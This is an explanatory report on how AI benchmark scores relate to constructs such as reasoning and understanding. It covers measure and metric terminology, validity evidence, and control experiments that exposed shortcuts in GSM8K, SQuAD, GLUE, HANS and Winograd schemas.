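# Measures and metrics in AI research: what benchmark scores capture and how they mislead

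## What "measure" and "metric" mean, and how a concept becomes a score

AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a calculation for scoring a system's output on them. A researcher runs a system on every item, applies the calculation to the output, and reports a number, most often the percentage of items the system got right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and academics use them to argue that a new method beats an old one. Lawmakers have started to rely on benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

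People use benchmark scores to judge whether a model can reason, whether it understands what it reads, or whether a hospital could safely use it. Psychologists call a property of this kind, such as intelligence or personality, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and a test is an attempt to reveal it. A score can mislead because it never reflected the construct, or because it stopped reflecting it once people began using the score to guide decisions. The field's vocabulary blurs these two failures, so the terms need defining first.

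### Two words with no settled meaning

*Metrics and Measures*, by the software group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "measure" for concrete, objective attributes and "metric" for abstract or partly subjective ones. The number of lines in a program is a measure, while robustness and quality are metrics, which people use measures to approximate. The group adds that a 1999 document on evaluating collaboration systems gave the words the opposite meanings. In that document, metrics could be counted directly, often by machine, and measures were interpretations of one or more metrics.

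Other NIST authors distinguish the terms by purpose. *Cyber Security Metrics and Measures* (Black, Scarfone and Souppaya, 2009) defines metrics as tools for making decisions and measures as the objective data behind them. In *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), measures are the values that measurement produces, and metrics are the measures and other assessment results that an organisation uses to track progress against a set target. The software group would therefore call "robustness" a metric before anyone has measured it, while the security group would require a result and a target first. NIST cybersecurity staff have conceded that their field lacks a standard taxonomy even for "measurements" and "metrics".

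David Manheim's 2016 Ribbonfarm essay, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, distinguishes measures from metrics solely by how people use them. A number is a measure as long as people only describe or predict with it, and it becomes a metric when they start to make decisions by it. School test scores are a measure of learning until a school bases its graduation requirements on them. The calculation stays the same, but students and teachers now have a reason to try to raise the scores. Manheim gives the example of two statistics courses. Anyone who only wants to predict grades in the later course can use grades from the earlier one, whatever caused them. But a department cannot raise the later grades by marking the earlier course more generously, because the students will arrive knowing no more than before.

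In AI research, "metric" usually has a plainer sense. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mathematically defined function that quantifies some criterion, such as the correctness of an answer. The paper warns that evaluators sometimes mistake the function for the criterion, and then can no longer ask whether the function was a good choice. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific software. The number of stars a project has collected on GitHub, the code-sharing site, is a metric, but counting stars can't establish whether they indicate scientific impact.

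Both words have other meanings in mathematics. A measure is a function that assigns non-negative sizes to sets, and the size of a union of finitely or countably many non-overlapping sets must equal the sum of their sizes. A metric is a distance between points that is zero exactly when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and is never longer directly than through a third point.

From here on, this report uses "metric" and "measure" in fixed senses, close to those of Malviya-Thakur and colleagues. A metric is a defined, repeatable calculation whose result people use to score, compare or steer, whether or not it reflects any construct. A measure is a procedure and its result, backed by evidence that the result reflects the construct. Calling a metric a measure is therefore a claim that needs support. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score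 as a statement about the construct.

Manheim's point still holds with this choice of words, but whether anybody uses a score as a target is a separate question from whether the score reflects the construct. A reading test that no developer has ever trained for may still be a poor test of reading, because the items give their answers away. Even a good test tends to become a worse measure once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. The two problems also need different repairs. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) separates choosing metrics closer to the true goal from stopping people from gaming whatever gap remains. In a revised version, Manheim (2023) judged that researchers and managers recognise the need for metrics that match their goals but still often ignore it.

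### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced in measuring ideology or democracy. They adapt a four-level scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

The top level is the background concept, the loose cluster of things people mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition of what one would observe and how the observations add up to an amount. From that definition they build measurement instruments, such as question sets, instructions for annotators, scoring rules and ways of averaging. Applying the instruments to data produces numbers, called measurements. Researchers also check the instruments and measurements for validity, a process Wallach and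 colleagues call interrogation. In the vocabulary above, interrogation turns the output of a metric into a measure.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning one. To systematize it, a researcher might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then use social psychology and linguistics to identify patterns in demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is then the number of times these patterns occur. The researcher makes practical decisions about who counts the patterns only after these steps. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

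Separating the definition from the instrument helps show which one an objection applies to. If a colleague notices that the list of patterns omits slurs, the fault is in the definition, and better annotators will not fix it. An auditor may instead find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total, which is a fault in the instrument and leaves the definition unchanged. If the definition is written down, people can also object to it without reading any code. People with disabilities, for example, may object that the list leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational".

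Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed.

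A related proposal, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, extends the demand for explicit definitions to every term in the phrase "the amount of a concept in a population of instances". "Amount", for example, could mean an average or a worst case. A system that demeans someone once in a thousand conversations looks good on the average but bad on the worst case.

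Salaudeen and colleagues accept most of this but argue for working in the opposite direction, starting from the score and asking which claims it can support. Much of the work on validity concerns the design of better instruments, while most people who use scores have to use existing ones. Even a flawed benchmark can support a modest claim. Their approach suits the benchmark that follows.

### GSM8K, level by level

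*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers released that year. People wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The test set contains 1,319 problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues identify GSM8K's construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving short free-form answers to school word problems, and its metric as exact match.

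Mathematical reasoning, the background concept, has several competing meanings in education research alone. Wallach and colleagues list GSM8K among the mathematics benchmarks whose makers mostly did little to systematize the concept. Cobbe and colleagues wrote of "informal reasoning ability" and said the difficulty lay in reading a question properly and then reasoning through the steps. Bean and colleagues would like those two skills tested separately, since a wrong answer may come from a misreading. The problems also require arithmetic, which models in 2021 often got wrong, so Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator. The calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so a laboratory that omits it is testing something slightly different under the same name.

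In one of their sample items, Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk one morning, 82 that evening and 18 fewer the next morning than on the first. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each. To find her revenue, the solver has to calculate 68 − 18 = 50, add 68 + 82 + 50 = 200, subtract 24 to get 176, and multiply by 3.5 to get $616.

Exact match ignores nearly all of that. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, the experimenters generated one response per question, used a text-matching pattern to pick out the last number in it, and counted the response as correct if that number equalled the key. Write $y_i$ for the model's response to item $i$, $e$ for the extraction rule, $a_i$ for the key and $n$ for the number of items. The score is then

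$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{e(y_i) = a_i\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two numbers agree and 0 if they do not. A response ending "she earned $616 by selling 176 gallons" would score 0 under this rule, because the last number is 176. Extraction gives more trouble on MATH, a harder benchmark whose answers include fractions and roots. According to *Skywork-Math* (2024), different evaluation programs shift accuracy there by up to 5%.

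The answer key can also be wrong. In another of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, six people at a party share 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3, gets 25, and gives the answer as 11, so a model that correctly answered 14 would be marked wrong. After quality checks, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors this serious. That could still mean up to 26 of 1,319 problems, which matters little when comparing scores of 50% and 70% but makes it hard to compare 97% with 98%.

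### What a score of 90% can support

A score of 90% looked remote in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, naively by their own account, from models of up to 175 billion parameters and estimated that a score of 80% would require 10 million billion parameters. Leading models have long since passed 90% at a tiny fraction of that size. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 1,187 of the 1,319 items, or about 90%. People could use that result to support any of the claims below, ordered from narrowest to widest.

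| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The extracted answers matched the key on 90% of the items | The report of the run is accurate |
| The model gave the right answer to 90% of these problems | The key is right, and the extraction rule reads the answers properly |
| It would do about as well on new problems of the same kind | The items are a fair sample, and the model did not meet them in training |
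| It can do school word problems in general | Success does not depend on the phrasing, numbers or length typical of GSM8K |
| It can reason mathematically in several steps | Right answers come from sound steps, with no easier route to them |
| It can reason, or it understands mathematics | School arithmetic is a fair stand-in for the wider ability |
| It can do a job that calls for reasoning | The link between score and work holds for the product, the users and the conditions of that job |

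Statistics can help estimate how the model would score on new problems of the same kind. If the items were a random sample, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1319}$, or about 0.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 88.4% to 91.6%. That interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled, not for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops on a fresh set of similar questions as a likely sign that GSM8K is contaminated, but they still judge it generally valid as a benchmark of performance on grade-school mathematics questions.

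For some models, a GSM8K score has been a poor guide to skill at word problems in general. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and varied details such as names and numbers. Gemma-7b, a small model of that period, got 50% of the original questions right and 25.6% of the variants. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but it shows that the assumption in the table can be false and that a researcher can check it.

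It is harder to check whether right answers come from sound steps, because exact match ignores the steps. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. In *CHAMP* (2024), annotators marked the first wrong step in solutions to competition problems by four models, including GPT-4. Significantly fewer solutions were correct throughout than had a correct final answer. Yes-or-no questions widen that gap, since an answer such as 616 is much harder to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions more broadly how far answer-scored mathematics sets test reasoning at all, however hard the problems are.

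But when Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer with no working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The working evidently helped the model reach correct answers, even if nobody had verified each line.

Wider claims need a different kind of support. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes slightly beyond that result, but claiming that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning goes far beyond it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, describes the second claim as a common overgeneralisation. Bean and colleagues identify the same problem with GSM8K, when readers take success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

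More items of the same kind would not relieve that strain. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", a word that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things examined after it. These observations therefore can't show which hypothesis is right. Similarly, "can reason", "can do word problems" and "can do word problems that sound like these" may predict the same results on all 1,319 items and differ only on items of another kind.

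Reynolds is concerned with the claim at the bottom of the table. One study may show that GSM8K scores reflect reasoning, and another that reasoning predicts good work in an accounts office. Together they support a prediction from GSM8K scores to office work only if "reasoning" means the same thing in both studies, for the same system under the same conditions. An employer could instead support the claim by testing the product directly on the firm's own accounts, without using a benchmark or deciding whether the product reasons.

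### Understanding as a construct

Understanding is more contested than multi-step reasoning. Some philosophers hold that it requires consciousness or experience of the world, and that no test of behaviour could establish it. Others think it consists in what a person or system can do. A benchmark cannot settle that dispute, because it can only test a version of the concept that has observable signs. Three such versions are explaining, applying and generalising, and the example of Mrs. Lim's milk can illustrate all of them.

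If understanding means being able to explain, a model understands the problem when it can say why the 24 gallons are subtracted before the multiplication and can find the mistake in someone else's solution. To test this, a researcher has to grade the reasons as well as the answer. The test can mislead because a model may have learned the explanation along with the problem, or may give a sound explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

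Applying means using the same knowledge in a task that isn't presented as a mathematics problem, such as noticing that a dairy's invoice charges for milk that never left the farm. Success is impressive, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may know the arithmetic but not how invoices work.

By one definition, a model generalises if it still answers correctly when a problem's surface details change. This definition is the easiest to turn into a benchmark, and *GSM-Symbolic* contains several tests of it. Gemma-7b got 3.1% right when the researchers made the problems two clauses longer, and 8.7% when they added an irrelevant remark. People also make more mistakes on longer problems, so a drop like this is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline for the same changes.

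Someone can meet one version of "understanding" without meeting another. Many schoolchildren can solve the milk problem with any numbers but cannot explain why the method is right. The standard GSM8K score is evidence only of generalising to new problems in the same style. Anyone who writes that a model scoring 90% "understands" arithmetic should therefore say which version they mean, and will probably need another test to support the claim.

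### Kinds of evidence for validity

Psychologists have sorted the evidence that can connect a score to a construct into kinds. The definitions in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) and in the work of Salaudeen and colleagues are close to each other:

- Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole construct, including the parts that are hard to test.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct or a closely related one.
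- Discriminant validity is the absence of a close link with tests of things that ought to be distinct from the construct.
- Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted outside standard, either at the same time or later, as when a score predicts performance in use.

Specialists disagree about how these kinds of validity relate to construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* treats them all as evidence for or against it, as does the definition given earlier. Salaudeen and colleagues place convergent and discriminant validity under construct validity but keep content and criterion validity separate, because a test can be useful before anyone knows what it tests. If olympiad scores reliably predict marks in college linear algebra, a college may use them for that purpose even while psychologists disagree about whether the scores reflect reasoning or pattern recognition.

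The evidence for GSM8K's validity is uneven. By design, it includes no proofs and nothing beyond early algebra, so it covers school arithmetic well but mathematics as a whole poorly. Agreement with other word-problem benchmarks is easy to find but hard to interpret, since two tests with the same flaw will also agree. On discriminant validity, Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that results on some mathematics benchmarks vary with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning. Criterion validity requires an outside standard, and there is no universally accepted one for mathematical reasoning in machines. When psychologists lack such a standard, they map how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things they can observe, then test the map piece by piece. Salaudeen and colleagues consider AI constructs to still lack an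 explicit map of this kind.

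## Language tests whose scores were read as understanding

Between 2016 and 2021, language models surpassed the human scores on one English benchmark after another. Companies and journalists often took this to mean that machines could now read or understand language. Over the same years, other researchers ran control experiments to check for shortcuts, which are features of a test that let a system answer correctly without the ability in question. They altered the items so that anyone who understood the text could still answer them, but a system relying on a shortcut could not.

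### SQuAD and the headlines of January 2018

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph, so a system only has to mark where the answer starts and stops. Researchers score systems by exact match with a reference answer and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The best model in the paper had an F1 of 51.0, compared with 86.8 for people.

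In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44 and 82.650 on exact match, just above the human score of 82.304. Fortune's headline was *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*, and Donlon (2018) titled a report on the news *For the First Time, AI Beats Humans at Reading Comprehension*.

Those leads were 0.1 and 0.3 of a percentage point over a human score that nobody had intended as a standard of human reading. In Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explains that the SQuAD team tested people to check the quality of the questions. The team took one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with the other workers' answers. Workers had about 24 seconds and earned 6 cents per question. When one worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two gave "Scottish Parliament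 building", the disagreement lowered the human score.

People scored 91.2 by F1, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). The nine-point gap between the two metrics suggests that many human "errors" were disagreements about where an answer should start or end. The human score also depends on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD by one method, while the SQuAD team had found 90.5 by another. A human score that can shift ten points with the method is a poor basis for a claim that depends on a third of a point.

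The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Next Web that week, objected that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them. Jia and Liang had published evidence for this view six months earlier in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They ended each SQuAD paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program wrote the sentence by changing the names, numbers and key words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

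Jia and Liang tested a system on a paragraph about John Elway, who was 38 when he led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system correctly answered Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Adding an extra sentence lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers tried up to five versions of the sentence for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. When they picked one version at random, the models averaged about 46. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a randomly picked version, so the extra sentence was not confusing in itself.

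The sixteen models did not include the two record-breaking systems of January 2018, so the experiment can't show how those systems reached their scores. It does show that a system could score around 80 on SQuAD while failing to tell a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with the question. SQuAD's makers observed in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) that reading systems tend to guess when a paragraph doesn't contain the answer, and they released a second version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions. Systems later passed the human score on that version too.

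### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the word-overlap rule

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so anyone who reported a GLUE score also named the ability it was supposed to measure, whereas SQuAD's name describes its task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (*GLUE*, 2018) wanted to encourage models that could share linguistic knowledge across tasks, when most systems did only one. GLUE has nine tasks, nearly all of which require judgements about a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the headline score is the average across tasks.

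When the GLUE benchmark launched, the best systems scored about 70. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a method that trains a network to fill in missing words in a huge body of text, then trains it further (fine-tunes it) on examples of a particular task. BERT scored 80.5, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the human score of 87.1. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human score in *Human vs. Muppet* by testing non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and they called it a conservative estimate.

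Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded with eight harder tasks, which they offered as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. Less than two years later, in January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3, above the human score of 89.8, as Gilbane reported at the time. Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI", but acknowledged in the next sentence of its announcement that the model was by no means at human level.

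The human baseline in this comparison was again weak. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that on most SuperGLUE tasks people answered a sample of 100 items while systems answered the full test set. For BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the test. They also found errors in the answer keys. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the keys may be marked right on such an item when a careful reader is marked wrong.

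SuperGLUE also has a diagnostic set, covering logic, word meaning and world knowledge, that doesn't count towards the average. People score 76.6 on it. Of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list, four scored between 67.8 and 72.9, and the one in first place scored −0.4, no better than chance. Such an odd score may come from a faulty submission, but it didn't affect the ranking.

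The best-known control experiment on a GLUE task concerns MNLI, in which a system must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were simply answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fitted the rule and only 261 went against it, so a model would have gained little from learning a better one.

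McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate a test, HANS, in which the rule gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong one for the rest. HANS covers three versions of the rule. The broadest ignores word order, the second applies only when the words form an unbroken run, and the third only when they form a complete grammatical unit. BERT, which had scored 84% on MNLI, got at least 95% of the HANS items right for each version when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions, in that order, while guessing would have scored 50%.

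HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers got 76% and three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers did about as well when the rule worked (75%) as when it didn't (77%), so the rule probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS. Its HANS score rose to practically 100% on every part, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Nobody could have told from the MNLI scores that the two versions of BERT behaved completely differently on sentences such as the one about the actor and the judge.

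The extra training only partly fixed the problem. When the researchers left one type of passive sentence out of it, BERT got 0% on that type, probably because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one learned from similar passives, which all had the opposite answer.

*UNMASK* (2026) repeated the original comparison and found the same pattern. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Training that discounted shortcuts the researchers had identified raised the score on those HANS items to 54.3%, with wide variation between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by less than a point.

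Samuel Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, told Quanta Magazine that no single trick solves all of GLUE, but that many shortcuts help. He thought BERT had learned "something substantial about language" without understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way. The HANS results fit that view. BERT needed only a modest amount of extra data to start using word order, so it probably had much of the grammatical knowledge already, and training on MNLI had not required it to use that knowledge.

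### An argument test that a few words gave away

The argument reasoning comprehension task looks much harder to cheat on. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions. The system must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded that a system could not solve it from the words and phrases alone, because early models had failed.

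In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) report that BERT's best run scored 77% on a test of choosing which of two assumptions makes an argument work. Untrained people average 80%. Taken at face value, the score meant that BERT could follow everyday arguments almost as well as an untrained person. Niven and Kao did not believe this, and they found that certain words, above all "not", appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one.

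The small invented data set below shows how useful a single word can be. The claim in each row is a piece of advice.

| Claim and reason | Right assumption | Wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella, since it may rain | The umbrella does not leak | The umbrella leaks |
| Cycle to work, since the road is flat | The road is not icy | The road is icy |
| Buy the house, since it is cheap | The house is not damp | The house is damp |
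| Hire Ann, since she speaks Greek | The clients do not speak English | The clients speak English |
| Eat the soup, since it is hot | The soup is not spoiled | The soup is spoiled |
| Sow the beans, since the soil is warm | Frost is not likely | Frost is likely |
| Take the train, since it is fast | The train runs today | The train does not run today |
| Ask Tom, since he was there | Tom remembers it | Tom does not remember it |
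| Visit the museum, since it is free | The museum is open | The museum is closed |
| Sell the car, since petrol is dear | The bus is reliable | The bus is unreliable |

Suppose a system looks only for the word "not". It picks the assumption that contains the word, and guesses if neither does. Niven and Kao describe such a cue with two numbers. Coverage, $\xi$, is the share of items in which the word appears in one assumption but not the other, here 8 of 10. Productivity, $\pi$, is the share of those items in which the word marks the right answer, here 6 of 8. The system's expected score is

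$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2} = 0.8 \times 0.75 + \frac{0.2}{2} = 0.7.$$

It scores 70% without reading a single claim or reason.

Giving every item a twin with the opposite claim removes the cue. If the advice is *not* to take the umbrella even though it may rain, the right assumption is that the umbrella leaks. Both twins offer the same two assumptions, so the system makes the same choice for both and gets exactly one right. It now scores 8 out of 16 on the items with "not" and, on average, 2 out of 4 on the rest, for an expected total of 50%. Somebody who follows the arguments still gets all 20 right.

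Niven and Kao did this to the real test. BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its average was 50%.

The word "not" alone can't explain the original score. On the test items, its coverage was 0.77 and its productivity only 0.52, so by the formula above, a system using only this cue would score about 52%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, without the claim and reason, its best run still reached 71%, even though it had no argument to comprehend. Researchers have since run the same kind of check on image benchmarks by withholding the image.

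They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. They based this partly on adding up scores: 71 points from the assumptions alone, four more when the model is also given the reason, and two more when it is given the claim, for a total of 77. This is shaky, because each figure is the best of 20 runs. On average, adding the reason or the claim to the assumptions lowered BERT's score. The twin items are much better evidence. A system scores 50% on them when its answer does not depend on the claim, and no one can judge an argument while ignoring the claim it is meant to support.

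### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The contest was to show each system only one sentence of a pair, chosen at random, so that a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right half the time.

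People answer such questions without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque and his collaborators therefore expected that a machine would need common sense to answer them. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe how this expectation failed. Two of them had helped build the test, and another had written the first system to do much better than chance.

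In the only formal contest of the Winograd Schema Challenge, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a qualifying round of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a fine-tuned language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. People get about 95%. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but had failed as a test of commonsense reasoning.

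Some of the schemas were flawed because common word associations gave away the answer. If a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. One group of researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so this flaw can't fully explain higher scores. Another group changed the training data, the form of the task and the scoring to close several loopholes at once, and the models' performance fell significantly.

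WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, was meant to be more robust than the original schemas. Its makers told crowdworkers to avoid giveaway associations, then used software to remove items that still had them. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the best model at the time scored 79.1% on WinoGrande and over 90% on the original schemas, while people scored 94% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the WinoGrande items badly made, which might explain part of the models' drop, though people still did well.

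What counts as a shortcut is less clear here than with HANS. Knowing that roofs get repaired is arguably common sense, even if a model learned it by counting words. The stronger objection is that a model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be able to use what it has learned only for pronoun questions. Someone who understands why a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase can also pack the suitcase, or notice a mistake in a story about packing. Kocijan and colleagues blame their own assumption that because people solve these sentences with common sense, a machine would have to as well.

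Several researchers had warned the organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a February 2011 email, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever techniques for solving Winograd schemas but no progress on understanding. Others suggested asking systems to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against that because they saw no clear way to grade explanations.

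### Whether a fixed set of tasks can stand for a general ability

Each of these controls exposed a fault in a particular test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no test of general abilities can be free of such faults. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room", then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

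One argument against reading these scores as understanding is that understanding language means coping with an open-ended range of texts, situations and purposes, while any data set is finite. Particular people chose its contents at a particular time, in a particular language. A high score therefore shows that a system can handle those contents, but nothing in the data set justifies extending the claim to everything else. Adding more tasks does not change the problem, because the collection is still finite.

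"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" uses GLUE and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as its two main examples. It criticises GLUE for covering only English, barely testing negation, and not testing what speakers imply without stating it. It also objects that GLUE mixes knowledge of language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit, and that its tasks did not come from any theory of what understanding consists of. The way SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen supports this last objection. Wang and colleagues put out a public call, received about 30 proposals, and discarded many because of licensing problems, awkward formats or high scores by existing models. Those are sensible ways to choose tasks for a contest, but they do not produce a representative sample of language understanding.

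Applied generally, the argument would discredit every exam, since every exam is finite. Yet a forty-minute driving test still gives some evidence of how a person will drive next year. Kocijan and colleagues, who do little to defend their own benchmark, accept that nearly all tests are proxies and see no harm in one if the gap between the test and its target is reasonably small. But GLUE has no account of the population its items are meant to represent. Pollsters can generalise from a thousand voters because they know who the voters are. Nobody has a comparable list of the situations that call for understanding language, so nobody can say how large GLUE's gap is.

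Raji and colleagues explicitly accept that benchmarks are useful. They recommend them for concrete tasks with a defined scope, along with other methods such as error analysis and test items designed systematically to probe one skill at a time. HANS is close to the kind of test they have in mind.

GLUE gave researchers a common way to compare methods, and it showed early on that a model with general training on raw text could adapt to many tasks better than models designed for each. Wang and colleagues cite the amount and quality of the research it prompted as evidence of its value, and Raji and colleagues agree that GLUE was where BERT first proved itself. The finding about general training has held up well, since nearly all later language models begin with the same kind of training. It concerns which method works better, so it would be true even if no system on the leaderboard understood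 language.

### What later models' scores add

ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, did badly on these tests. In early 2023 it scored 58.0 on COPA, a SuperGLUE task that asks which of two sentences gives the cause or effect of a third, and where guessing gives 50. The five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored between 97.4 and 99.4. Those systems had trained on examples in COPA's format, while ChatGPT had to answer without any. Few people who had used ChatGPT would have concluded that it barely understood causes, or that it understood them less well than the specialised systems did. Familiarity with the format evidently raised scores a great deal.

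In 2019, the best specialised model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so BERT's failures are not evidence of what they can't do.

Researchers have continued to use the controls. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on inference tests that include HANS. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) uses 3,000 ordinary MNLI items alongside 3,000 HANS items for each of the three versions of the word-overlap rule. This design lets a researcher examine the gap between a model's MNLI and HANS scores as well as the scores themselves. A model that follows the rule will do much worse on the HANS items where the rule gives the wrong answer, however high its MNLI score is.

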